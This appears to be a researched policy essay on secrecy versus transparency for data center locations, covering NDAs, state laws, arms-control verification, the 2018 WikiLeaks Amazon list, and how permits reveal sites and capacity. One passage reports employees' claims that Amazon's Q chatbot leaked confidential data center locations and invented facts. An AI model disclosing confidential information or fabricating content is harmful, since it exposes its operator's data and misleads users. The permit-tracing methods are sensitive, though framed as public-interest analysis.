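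The researchers also found more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities, local governments and private individuals. A federal website showed the location of one offshore oil platform, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map.

RAND found that the information needed to choose and locate a target was abundant, but the information needed to plan an attack, such as a site's layout and current security practices, was scarce. Withholding locations would therefore rarely be a major obstacle to attackers, and details of the interior deserved more care. Attackers who lacked information about one target could also choose another or change the type of attack.

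RAND's findings support the skeptics on addresses, within limits. The study covered places like dams, refineries and power plants, which mostly have names and are hard to overlook, and it examined government data rather than the private records of companies trying to stay unnoticed. The researchers also did not rule out that public data gave attackers some special benefit. They made an exception for weak points that are not obvious or widely known, such as a choke point in a telecommunications network, and some data centers may fit that description. Schneier disagreed about such hubs, arguing in 2004 that attackers already target them, so defenders should protect them and add backups instead of trying to hide them.

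In the 22 years since the study, satellite images and online maps have become much easier to get, so withholding a location is even less likely to stop anyone. But RAND did not examine what someone could learn by combining data from several sources. That was slow work in 2004, and software now does much of it with little effort. Combined records might reveal the layouts and weak points that RAND found scarce, so operators may have more reason to protect those details now than they did then.

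### The reply from defenders of secrecy

Kerckhoffs's rule that a system must not require secrecy still allows its owner to add some. Knowino's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the computer scientist Steve Bellovin, who advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system in detail. A former official had told him that one American government security center routinely assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. If a design was secure under that assumption, Bellovin saw nothing wrong with adding secrecy as another obstacle. For example, British codebreakers working on Germany's Enigma machine lost time because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors.

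Even an author who helped popularize the slogan "security through obscurity" thinks people misuse it. His *Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, a research center at Purdue University, defends secrecy because it makes attackers work harder and raises their risk of exposure, the same reasons that supporters of unmarked buildings give. But it warns owners not to depend on secrecy as their primary protection.

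More cautious defenders of secrecy accept that the facts are already public and ask people not to spread them further. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, urged scientists, journalists and the public to treat such restraint as a civic duty. Nilsson had asked for much the same on the NANOG list. But this approach can fail if even one person spreads the facts anyway.

Both camps can therefore agree that an operator should build as if the data center's address were public. Outsiders can't easily judge whether operators do so, because operators also keep the details of their security private, often for good reasons. The camps still disagree about how much protection secrecy adds. Schneier himself allowed that secrecy keeps "dumb" terrorists uninformed, so its value depends partly on how many would-be attackers are of that kind.

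## The case for making locations public

Secrecy about a data center also keeps information from people who have no wish to attack it. Advocates of openness argue that residents can't object to a project they haven't heard of, though they live with its noise and pollution, share their water supply with it and may pay more for electricity. Advocates also argue that governments can trust a rival to respect limits on AI, or deter it from racing ahead, only if they can see its largest data centers.

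### What residents of Boyce knew, and when

Applied Digital is building its Delta Forge 1 campus on former farmland near Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Hawkins, reporting for NPR in August 2026, used public records to reconstruct how the project got there. People at Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses, signed nondisclosure agreements with the company in December 2024. The members of the local board that negotiated the deal signed theirs in January 2026. At least five state senators and the assessor of Rapides Parish, the equivalent of a county, also signed.

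Residents began hearing rumors in late 2025. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, said people who asked officials got no answer or were told the details were confidential. On April 23 the board approved the deal at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, residents pressed the board and the company about water, power and the environment. Officials said an outside study had found negligible environmental impact, then admitted they would not release the study. Foster Hensel, a beekeeper who lives a few miles from the site, had learned of the project only weeks before his interview, according to Hawkins (2026), in *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal*.

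The site was already public when the board voted. Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana’s data center boom reaches new heights* (2026) identified Applied Digital's property at Boyce on March 30. It also reported that the board had created a special district there in February, which allowed officials to issue bonds for the project and negotiate payments in place of taxes. An attentive reader of the local news could have learned the location and the developer in time for the April meeting. But people who know a data center's location still have little basis for an argument if they don't know how much water it will use or how much tax it will pay.

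Type Investigations (2026) reported that Abigail Whittington heard in November 2025 that a data center might be coming to Shreveport, in northwest Louisiana. She asked the mayor and her state legislators, who had all signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. On February 23 the governor announced a $12 billion Amazon project. Danny McCormick, a state representative from the parish, said he hadn't known about it either. Nobody had asked him to sign an NDA, and he thought this was probably because they knew his views on the subject.

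Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana Economic Development, argued that NDAs let her agency bring more officials into the discussions, and earlier. She said a community that doesn't want data centers should zone against them in advance. Bruce Hamilton, who directs a First Amendment clinic at Tulane University, replied that towns can't be expected to legislate against every kind of development before it arrives. Louisiana gives the public a say later, through comment periods on environmental permits and an elected commission that must approve the power supply. Public comments can still change a permit, but the tax breaks and site are usually settled by then.

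### Google's water use in The Dalles

In The Dalles, Oregon, residents knew where Google's data centers were, but there was a dispute over how much water the data centers used. In 2021, while Google was seeking water for two more data centers, The Oregonian/OregonLive asked the city for the figures, and the city refused, calling them a trade secret. When the county district attorney ordered their release, the city sued the newspaper to block it, and Google covered the legal costs. The city council approved a new water agreement with Google that November, while the lawsuit was still pending.

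The city dropped the case in December 2022, after 13 months, and released ten years of records. Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years and made up more than a quarter of the city's total. Google now publishes annual water use for individual data centers, so the figure was probably never much of a trade secret. It would also have been almost useless to an attacker.

An address alone doesn't give residents much. In The Dalles and Boyce, people could find the site before the key vote but still couldn't get the facts they wanted to argue about. Location matters most at the beginning, because residents can't ask for anything else until they know that a project exists and where it is.

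### How common the agreements are

Nobody has a national count of NDAs between data center developers and officials. The best figure comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found them in 25 of 31 localities (about 80%) with an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. Hawkins describes the same count as 25 of 31 projects. In Wisconsin, four of seven major projects had NDAs, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

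Records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024. Some had nothing to do with data centers, including one the lieutenant governor signed to discuss a golf tournament. The practice is new there. Type Investigations found that no elected official signed an NDA with the state's development agency in the previous governor's last four years.

Other cases suggest how late the public can find out about a data center. Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Amazon and the developer Beale Infrastructure negotiated a 290-acre campus in Tucson, Arizona, under NDAs for nearly two years. In Memphis, residents learned of xAI's Colossus data center weeks before it began operating.

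### Which states have restricted them

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to ban these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature by August 21, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). The bill would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that withhold information about data centers of 100 MW or more from the public (Delaware General Assembly, 2026, *Senate Bill 312*). It passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3 (LegiScan, 2026, *DE SB312*), then went to the governor.

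In August 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order that prohibits NDAs for data center projects. The ban covers agencies under the governor's control (Spotlight PA, 2026), so it doesn't directly bind a township negotiating with a developer.

Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), an earlier version of the bill, would have prohibited agencies from signing such nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), but Sexton (2026) reported in May that the enacted law does not. The law instead limits how long information can stay confidential. Florida keeps certain information about a company's plans confidential for 12 months and normally allows a 12-month extension. According to Karbowski (2026), the new law removes the extension for data centers. Under the final text, Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484, 2nd Engrossed* (2026), the information can stay confidential for 180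 days after the state issues a final order for a signed project, so residents may still learn the details after the deal is done. The sponsor told the Miami Herald that he would return to the subject of NDAs in the next session.

An Oklahoma bill requires a large electricity user that buys land to notify the state's utility regulator, the county commissioners and the adjacent property owners within 60 days, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Because the notice comes after the purchase, a developer can still hide its identity from the seller, but it can't keep the purchase from the neighbors past the 60-day deadline.

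The same survey found that bills were still active in Michigan and Ohio in July and had stalled or been defeated in nine states. Michigan's House had already passed a bill in 2025 to stop legislators from signing NDAs. Type Investigations also reports that California has banned the practice.

North Dakota's debate shows why these bills fail. Senate Bill 2406 would have let agencies revoke a company's permit over a prohibited NDA. Its sponsor, Tim Mathern, said people near Harwood had learned of an Applied Digital project six weeks before the company planned to break ground. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026) reported that Governor Kelly Armstrong thought the existing open records law sufficient, and that industry groups feared losing a project over "a paperwork violation". Two days later the Senate rejected the bill 32–15 (Beach, 2026, *Data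 center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*). Opponents fairly objected that the bill punished the company for an official's breach of the law. But a ban without penalties would have added little to a records law whose enforcement even Armstrong said was open to debate.

### Whether any of this is for security

Developers defend nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) as ordinary business. At the November 2026 conference that Saxena covered, Stacie McDonald called them "common business practices" that economic development agencies had long used. She admitted that NDAs had become "the curse word of the data center community". She thought residents who ask about them want to know who took part in the negotiations and who was left out.

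Bourgeois gave some of the same commercial reasons as the developers, and added that a company scouting several states doesn't want one state to know what another is offering. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group critical of corporate power, considers this an argument against NDAs. He traces their aggressive use to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, in which every competing city and state had to sign an NDA. He said offers reached billions of dollars because no bidder knew what the others were offering.

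Bourgeois, like McDonald, didn't mention attackers. The timing of the secrecy also looks commercial, as it did with Google in Midlothian. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital told North Dakota legislators that the company's NDA there lasted about six weeks and ended as the project entered permitting.

Amazon's behavior is more telling because it cites security when it withholds data center addresses from its customers. In October 2026 it said it no longer used NDAs with local governments, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. Local officials have to know where a data center is before they can approve it, and Amazon apparently decided it could accept their being free to talk about it.

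Microsoft had made the same promise in March, after five Wisconsin communities signed NDAs tied to possible projects. OpenAI followed in the week of the November midterm elections, but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. OpenAI's Wisconsin project is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency, so residents may notice less change than the promises suggest.

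Security could still be an unstated motive in some cases, and an NDA that covers engineering plans may protect details useful to an attacker. But officials can keep such plans confidential without hiding the project. One proposed amendment to the North Dakota bill made a similar distinction by allowing NDAs for information that state law already treats as confidential.

### What rival governments would need to see

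The strategic argument is that governments could more easily trust an agreement to limit AI training if they knew where each other's data centers were. Suppose two governments agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Each will worry that the other is secretly exceeding the cap, since a government that keeps its word could fall behind one that cheats. The largest training runs need many chips, and these have mostly gone into very large data centers. A government that can see the other's sites can estimate their computing power, which makes cheating riskier. Without that information, the cautious response is to assume the other side is cheating and keep building.

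Governments without an agreement might rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as physical strikes on data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to try. But the threat works only if rivals can find the project and judge how far along it is.

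The paper recommends building large AI data centers in remote areas, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a city. It also recommends more transparency between rivals, including inspections in which AI systems check that a project stays within agreed limits without exposing its code. The argument depends on what intelligence agencies and inspectors can learn, not on a public list of addresses.

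MAIM also requires data centers that a hostile state can find and damage, which is the opposite of what operators normally want. No company has a commercial reason to accept that. A government that thought it could win the race would have a strong reason to hide or fortify its data centers, especially when its rivals most needed to see them.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised a further objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold argued that governments that watch chips and data centers could miss a breakthrough that comes from better algorithms, or mistake harmless activity for a dangerous project and attack without cause. Visible buildings do little to solve either problem, because a satellite image of a data center doesn't show what the computers are doing.

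Outsiders can estimate a data center's power capacity by measuring its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains. The 13 American sites the hub covered at its launch together had as much computing capacity as about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That was roughly 15% of all the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide in the preceding several years.

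Most of the world's AI chips were therefore somewhere else. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs could ignore many of the smaller sites, as long as developers couldn't split one run among them. An agreement that limited total computing power, or particular uses of it, would need inspections or reports from the chips. Visible campuses would support the first kind of agreement much better than the second. Even under the first kind, each side would want assurance that the other had no undeclared campus, which depends on whether anyone can conceal one.

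### Which details only an attacker would want

Attackers can also read whatever officials publish for residents, so the risk of openness depends on how much detail is published. Noël's minimum list of what the public should know includes the developer and the operator, the size and number of the data centers, their expected water and energy use, the source of their power, the financial incentives, and the noise and light pollution. Residents can use those facts to challenge a rezoning or a tax break without needing floor plans or alarm settings.

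The table applies the same test to the seven things an operator may try to hide.

| Detail | Residents | A treaty partner | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Need it before approval | Needs it | Needs it to attack in person |
| Purpose | Need it before approval | Needs it | Wants it |
| Operator | Need it before approval | Needs it | Wants it if targeting a company |
| Tenant | Useful for judging the deal | Needs it to know who controls the computing | Wants it if targeting a company |
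| Capacity | Need it, with water and power use | Needs it | Can use it to pick a large target |
| Interior layout | Can do without it | Needs parts of it for inspections | Wants it badly |
| Workload | Can do without it | Needs it if the limits cover training | Wants it mainly for espionage |

The interior layout is the easiest detail to withhold, since residents don't need it and attackers want it. RAND found in 2004 that this kind of information was scarce while locations were already widely available, so protecting it still makes a difference. Disclosing capacity is a minor concern, because an attacker can usually see that a campus is large.

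Disclosure does conflict with security when it comes to the address and the names. Residents need them before officials approve a project, when nothing has been built and an attack would achieve little. The danger arises once the building is full of equipment, and by then nobody can make the address secret again. A town that insists on early disclosure therefore accepts a small permanent risk in exchange for a say in the decision. The size of that risk depends on whether an attacker would have found the building anyway.

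Treaty partners can avoid most of this trade-off by exchanging information privately. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their nuclear facilities, and the treaty barred both from releasing them to the public without agreement. Governments could declare AI data centers to each other in the same way. The strategic argument therefore does not require making addresses public, as long as rival governments receive them.

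Residents have no such private channel, because anything a whole town knows is effectively public. Pennsylvania has accepted this, and with its August order it published a map of every proposed data center that has engaged with the state's environmental regulator. The order also requires operators to report their energy and water use (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply*, 2026). At the time, 58 projects had approached the regulator, 15 had applied for at least one of its permits, and five had all the permits for their first phase. Because the map shows proposed projects, some of which may never go ahead, it can alarm a town needlessly, but it also gives an attacker few finished targets.

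## What WikiLeaks published about Amazon in 2018 and what followed

On October 11, 2018, WikiLeaks released an internal Amazon document from late 2015. According to *Amazon Atlas* (2018), the WikiLeaks page that introduced it, the document gave the addresses and some operational details of more than 100 data centers in 15 cities across nine countries. WikiLeaks also put the data centers on a map.

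The 2018 leak is the largest known breach of secrecy about data center locations, and it works as a rough experiment. Within a day, finding any building on the list took almost no effort. If secrecy had been holding attackers back, some sign of that might have appeared in the eight years since.

### What the document contained

The 20 pages read like a reference for employees who buy and ship equipment. They gave each facility a code, such as IAD or SYD followed by a number, and often named the colocation company that ran the building. Synek's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see* reports that many entries also listed a contact person with a phone number and email address. Some entries noted that deliveries needed special approval or that a site had no staff. Computer Weekly's *WikiLeaks goes public with alleged list of AWS datacentre locations* mentions shipping instructions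 and reminders about San Francisco's tax rules. The pages also linked to other internal pages that outsiders couldn't open.

The table shows the counts that Sverdlik (2018) gave in *WikiLeaks Publishes What It Says Is a List of Amazon Data Centers*.

| Area | Facilities on the list |
|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 38 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 8 |
| Seattle | 8 |
| Northeastern Oregon | 7 |
| Dublin | 7 |
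| Germany | 4 |
| Luxembourg | 3 |
| Japan | 12 |
| China | 9 |
| Australia | 8 |
| Singapore | 6 |
| Brazil | 6 |

These add up to 116, of which 61 were in the United States. Northern Virginia alone had about a third of the total.

At first, nobody outside Amazon could confirm that the document was real. Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018) dated it from its version history, which listed eight earlier versions between August and October 2015. Question marks had replaced the Japanese characters, probably because someone had run the file through a simpler program. Amazon declined to comment to Data Center Dynamics (DCD) and did not answer several other outlets in time for their articles. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because a confirmation would have shown readers that the addresses were reliable.

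The list is very probably genuine. By 2023 DCD was describing it without reservation as internal Amazon material. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, also now identifies an Amazon site in Loudoun County in its public registry with codes in the style used in the list.

### What was new

WikiLeaks stressed that only a few of the data centers were publicly tied to Amazon. Amazon mostly worked inside other companies' buildings, or under less recognizable names such as its subsidiary Vadata. The landlords on the list included Equinix, CyrusOne, Global Switch and Tata Communications. The addresses of such colocation buildings were mostly easy to find already, so the leak revealed only that Amazon was a tenant there. A lot of the press coverage went to one building where badges used the name "Vandalay Industries", a joke from the television comedy *Seinfeld*, but Axios judged that building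 an outlier.

In Sydney, six of the eight facilities were in other companies' buildings. iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked* reported that Amazon's relationship with Equinix was well known. The outlet's journalists had also often heard rumors about another landlord, NextDC, but they had not known about the two buildings that Amazon operated itself. Amazon had therefore kept its own buildings more secret than some of its rented space, at least from the local trade press.

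In the United States, people who asked for public records had already found many of Amazon's own buildings. In 2015 the environmental group Greenpeace requested the backup diesel generator permits issued to Amazon or its subsidiaries to estimate how much electricity the data centers used. The permits pointed to 23 data centers operating or under construction in Northern Virginia, where the leaked list has 38. Greenpeace found eight in the Bay Area, Oregon and Dublin combined, where the list has 22.

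The permits showed 31 data centers in four areas where the list shows 60. The comparison is loose because Greenpeace included unfinished buildings and the two counts may divide sites differently. But the gap is about what one would expect if Amazon rented many of the rest, because a landlord's generators would normally be on a permit in the landlord's name, and a search for Amazon's companies would miss them.

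In a later analysis, also from before the leak, Greenpeace tracked 32 Amazon projects at 14 locations in two Virginia counties, seven of them still in planning or construction, according to Data Center Frontier's *Amazon Approaches 1 Gigawatt of Cloud Capacity in Virginia*. Some of Amazon's sites were labeled on Google Maps, The Verge noted in 2019 in *Mapping out Amazon’s invisible server empire*.

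A patient researcher could have found most of what the leak revealed about Amazon's large American campuses. The leak revealed more about the space Amazon rents, because the leases that connect it to those buildings are private.

### WikiLeaks' reasons and the Pentagon contract

WikiLeaks' editor-in-chief told the press, "It is important for the public to know where their data is stored." On the release page, WikiLeaks also made an argument about concentrated power. Amazon then had 34% of the cloud infrastructure market and had held a $600 million contract with the CIA since 2013, yet the public knew only the general regions where it kept its machines. WikiLeaks turned the document into a puzzle game, the Quest of Random Clues, to encourage people to research the sites.

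iTnews was not persuaded. It objected that WikiLeaks never explained why the public needs to know where data is stored, especially as most governments already require some data to stay in the country. The reply to WikiLeaks could go further. An argument about market power or intelligence contracts needs the number of data centers and the names of the companies behind them, and perhaps the cities. It doesn't need the phone numbers of the people who work there.

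The timing suggests another motive. The release came on October 11, the day before bids were due for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a ten-year deal worth up to $10 billion to build a cloud for the Pentagon. Amazon was a leading contender, and WikiLeaks pointed out the deadline in its announcement. Sverdlik thought WikiLeaks might have been trying to influence the decision. It may also have held a grudge, since Amazon had stopped hosting its website in 2010, citing violations of Amazon's terms of service.

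Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld* speculated that the leak could hurt Amazon's bid for a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, but nothing public connects that decision to the leaked list. Amazon sued over the award, blaming pressure from President Trump, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021.

### No documented attack, move or change of policy

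No documented attack on a data center has been traced to the WikiLeaks list. The nearest candidate is the 2021 plot against an Amazon data center in Virginia. The plotter sent an informant a list of addresses, but the Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers* does not mention where he got them. According to SC Magazine, he spoke of 24 Amazon buildings in America, while someone working from the leaked list would have counted 61. That makes WikiLeaks a less likely source, though he could have seen part of the list or a summary of it.

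The leak also can't have guided the most serious attack on Amazon's data centers so far, because the list covers nine countries and the attack hit two others. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that in March 2026 Iranian drones struck two of the company's data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it.

There is no public record of Amazon leaving a building because of the leak. Moving out of the sites it owned would have been very expensive. Giving up a few racks in a landlord's building would have cost much less, and outsiders would probably not have noticed.

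Amazon still withheld the locations of individual data centers in November 2025, according to TTNews' *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Amazon may well have changed its security in ways it never announced, such as by replacing the contact details on the list or adding guards. Data Center Frontier's *Foiled Plot to Attack Amazon Reflects Changing Nature of Data Center Threats* describes the one period of heightened alert on record, which began in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler and became a target of online threats.

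Amazon still had some reason to stay silent after the leak, because the list became less complete each year as the company grew. Most of the buildings on it were still there in 2018, since companies rarely abandon a data center after three years. But the list included none of the regions Amazon had opened since 2015, and it left out the smaller "edge" sites that connect customers to Amazon's network.

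### The report about Amazon's chatbot

Five years later, Amazon's own software may have given away some data center locations. In late November 2023, the company announced Q, a chatbot for businesses that it promoted as more secure than consumer products like ChatGPT. Three days later, Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview* quoted internal documents in which employees warned that Q was leaking confidential data, including the locations of AWS data centers, internal discount programs and unreleased features. One employee marked the incident as "sev 2," a rating serious enough to page engineers at night.

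Amazon first responded that employees were sharing feedback in the usual way and that it had found no security issue as a result. After Platformer published the story, a spokesperson added, "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information."

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the employees' warning is less certain than it sounds because, according to the same documents, Q also made things up. It could have invented a plausible address for a data center that doesn't exist, and a user couldn't easily have told. The report doesn't say how many locations Q gave out, whether anyone checked them, or whether a customer ever saw one. DCD nevertheless added a line to its 2018 article saying that Q "began leaking AWS data center locations", which is a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

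Amazon's staff have to record the addresses somewhere to ship equipment and run the business, and in 2018 a single document exposed 116 sites. If the employees were right, the case resembles that leak in one respect, since a chatbot with access to such documents could also disclose the addresses.

### How much stayed hidden

A second leak, in November 2025, showed that outsiders had known about only a small part of Amazon's network. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025) reported that Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023, citing internal records that the investigative outlet shared with Bloomberg. Even if every facility on the 2015 list was still in use, the list would have covered only about one in eight of them. The comparison is inexact because the newer figure may include kinds of site that the older list left out.

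Commercial trackers had listed more of Amazon's data centers than WikiLeaks but had still missed about half. Baxtel counted 449 and DC Byte counted 364. In Germany, an online marketplace listed four, while the leaked records included 50. The total was less of a secret, because anyone could have estimated it at roughly 900 from public information. In late 2023 the head of AWS had said that Amazon had three times as many data centers as its nearest competitor, and Microsoft was then advertising about 300.

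Most of the sites outsiders missed were probably rented. In early 2024 Amazon was using more than 440 colocation data centers, through arrangements with at least 180 other companies. Some of these sites were just a few racks in one room, and the rented sites together supplied only about a fifth of Amazon's computing power. The trackers' counts therefore make Amazon look better hidden than it was, because a company can conceal hundreds of small rented rooms and still have most of its computers in buildings that people know about.

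### What the lack of attacks can show

Skeptics of secrecy can fairly cite the 2018 leak. A document with addresses, contacts and a map has been online for eight years, and no attacker is known to have used it. If the buildings' safety had depended on secrecy, they should have been attacked by now.

But attacks on data centers were rare before the leak too, and a change in the frequency of rare events takes a long time to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listed sites together faced a 1% chance of a serious attack each year and that the leak doubled it to 2%. The probability of eight years without an attack would then be 85% (0.98⁸), compared with 92% (0.99⁸) if the leak had made no difference. Those probabilities are too close for anyone to tell from the record whether the leak had doubled the risk. If the leak had raised the yearly risk to 25%, the chance of eight years without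 an attack would be only 10%. The record is therefore decent evidence against a large increase in danger but almost no evidence against a small one, and most supporters of secrecy claim only a small benefit.

The quiet after the leak may mean that the secret was worth little, because the landlords' addresses and many of Amazon's own could already be found. It may also mean that other defenses protected the sites, since a building with guards, fences and cameras is a hard target even for someone who has the address. In that case, secrecy could still have some value, because a site with weaker defenses might have fared worse after the same leak.

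The simplest explanation is that few people wanted to attack a data center, and those who did may not have known about the list. The Verge observed that the release got little attention, which it attributed largely to WikiLeaks' political decline. This explanation should worry operators more than the others, because the number of people with a grudge can change quickly while the list stays online. In January 2021, a decision about one Amazon customer brought threats against the company's data centers.

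The record also includes only attacks that people notice. An intelligence service that used the list to choose buildings to watch or landlords' employees to recruit would have good reason to keep that secret. The names of landlords and contacts would have helped it more than the street addresses, and Amazon had hidden the names better.

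## What permits, land records and power filings reveal

In the United States, a data center operator can leave its building unmarked, but it needs permission from several public bodies to build it. Its applications become records, most of which anyone can read. Someone who collects enough of them can learn a good deal of what the operator hoped to hide, though some details are much easier to find than others.

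### The records in order

The table lists eight records from a typical project, roughly in the order they appear. The steps overlap, and an operator may ask a utility for power before it owns the land.

| Record | Who holds it | What it usually discloses | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | County recorder or assessor | Address, acreage, legal name of the buyer | Purpose, company behind the buyer |
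| Zoning | City or county planners | Purpose, number and height of buildings, noise | Operator, tenant |
| Tax agreement | City, county or state | Promised investment, name of the company that signs | Parent company, tenant |
| Building permit | City or county, sometimes a state agency | Address, floor area, cost, dates | Operator, if the project has a code name |
| Air permit | State or local air regulator | Address, owner, generators, sometimes blueprints | Tenant, workload |
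| Water permit | City, water utility or river authority | Permit holder, permitted supply or discharge | Actual use |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Size and rough location, if published | Customer |
| Utility contract | State utility commission | New power plants and lines, often the customer | Prices, exact load |

Land records are easy to get but hard to use without a starting point. Mason McCallister, a realtor in Bells, Texas, had one because he saw survey markers near his home. The Texas Tribune reported in August 2026 that he searched property records and mapped the companies making deals with landowners around him. He also found a power plant permit held by a company with the same address as Black Mountain, a Fort Worth energy and infrastructure group. In March, after months of searching, he drove 100 miles to a town hall, where Black Mountain's chief executive confirmed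 that the company was exploring a data center near his home. A stranger would have had no reason to look in Bells, so secrecy does make a site harder to find at this stage.

That changes once the developer has to describe the building. In Hermantown, Minnesota, city filings from October 2025 gave the proposed buildings' height (50 feet) and noise levels, while the public knew the company only as a Fortune 50 business, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *50-foot-tall buildings, noise levels among details revealed in new filings* (2025). Code names don't hide a project's purpose either. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for "Project Pumpkin 3A" lists the address and describes a one-story, 761,000-square-foot data center that will cost $400 million and take until April 2028 to finish.

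Tax records can expose a shell company if its owner reuses the name. The Tribune reported that Meta negotiated tax breaks in Fort Worth and El Paso as Winner LLC and Wurldwide LLC. Subtxt Press, an independent project that compiles Texas tax exemptions for data centers, found Google listed as Design LLC at six sites. Google was using that name in The Dalles, Oregon, by 2006, so old newspaper coverage is enough to identify the company.

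Water records sometimes become news because something has gone wrong. Officials in Cheyenne, Wyoming, took away Goat Systems LLC's disposal permit because they worried that wastewater from a data center could spread dangerous bacteria. Heatmap identified Goat Systems as the firm Meta had put in charge of its $800 million Project Cosmo.

### Why backup generators give so much away

A data center has to keep running when the grid fails, so most have rows of large diesel generators. Their exhaust is harmful enough to require an air permit. The regulator needs to know which engines the operator will install to set limits, so the permit usually lists them. A permit that Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality issued for an Amazon data center in Loudoun County covers 26 generators of 2,500 kilowatts, two of 2,000 and one of 600 (Virginia DEQ, 2025). It also names the owner and gives the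 street address.

Under federal law, a company would struggle to argue that the site of a polluting plant is a trade secret. Emission data can't qualify as confidential under the Clean Air Act, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 114 Request* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines emission data to include a general description of the source's location, as far as needed to distinguish it from other sources. That description could be vaguer than a street address, and states have their own rules for the documents they hold.

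Virginia publishes air permits for data centers without waiting for a records request. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) listed about 195 permits on September 8, 2026. More than 50 name Amazon, and together they give over 150 building codes in the same style as those in a document WikiLeaks published in 2018. That document listed 38 Amazon facilities in Northern Virginia. Some of the newer codes may belong to buildings that don't exist yet, but the state's page covers far more of Amazon's own buildings there than the leak did. The page gives only the county for each one, but the permits give the addresses.

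A Virginia regulator publishes data center locations that Amazon withholds from its customers, and finding them takes a few minutes. The regulator's permit list is less helpful for some other companies. One permit belongs to Nova Mango Farms LLC. Its presence on the list shows that the site is a data center, but the name doesn't identify the operator.

### Estimating capacity from generators

Generators also give a rough estimate of capacity, because an operator that wants to run normally through a blackout needs enough of them to carry the full load. The estimate is the number of generators, excluding spares, times the rating of each.

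Heron Ridge, the invented company, applied for sixty generators. If each is rated at 3 MW, the total is 180 MW. Operators install spares in case some generators fail to start. If ten of the sixty are spares, the other fifty can supply 150 MW, which matches the load in the utility's filing. Total facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, so the computers would use 100 to 125 MW.

Real permits give similar totals. The generators at Amazon's Loudoun building total 69.6 MW, before any allowance for spares. In April 2026 the developer AVAIO applied to install 280 generators in Virginia totaling up to 840 MW, an average of 3 MW each. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* reports that the project is also known by the code name Project Hercules, but its size was still visible in the application.

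Estimating a data center's power capacity from its backup generators works worst on the sites that attract the most attention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a data center's peak demand, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the permit covers 62 backup generators totaling 170 MW, according to the blog post *The shadow grid is real*, while the approved grid connection is 1.2 GW. Someone who counted only the generators would have underestimated the campus's capacity by a factor of about seven. The site also has ten gas turbines, which its developer, Crusoe, described as backup in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. One likely reason for so little backup is that a company can pause the training of an AI model and resume it later, whereas hospital records must stay available.

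### Business Insider's national count

In the largest published investigation of this kind, Business Insider asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the air permits that regulate backup generators at data centers. It used the permits to identify each data center's location and owner, and estimated electricity use from the number and type of generators. Its *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive tracker* (2026) counted 1,416 data centers, built or approved by the end of 2025, in 45 states and Washington, DC.

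States issued permits for 176 new data centers in 2025, more than in any earlier year. If every permitted site opens, together they will use 224 to 359 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026). That is an average of about 26 to 41 GW.

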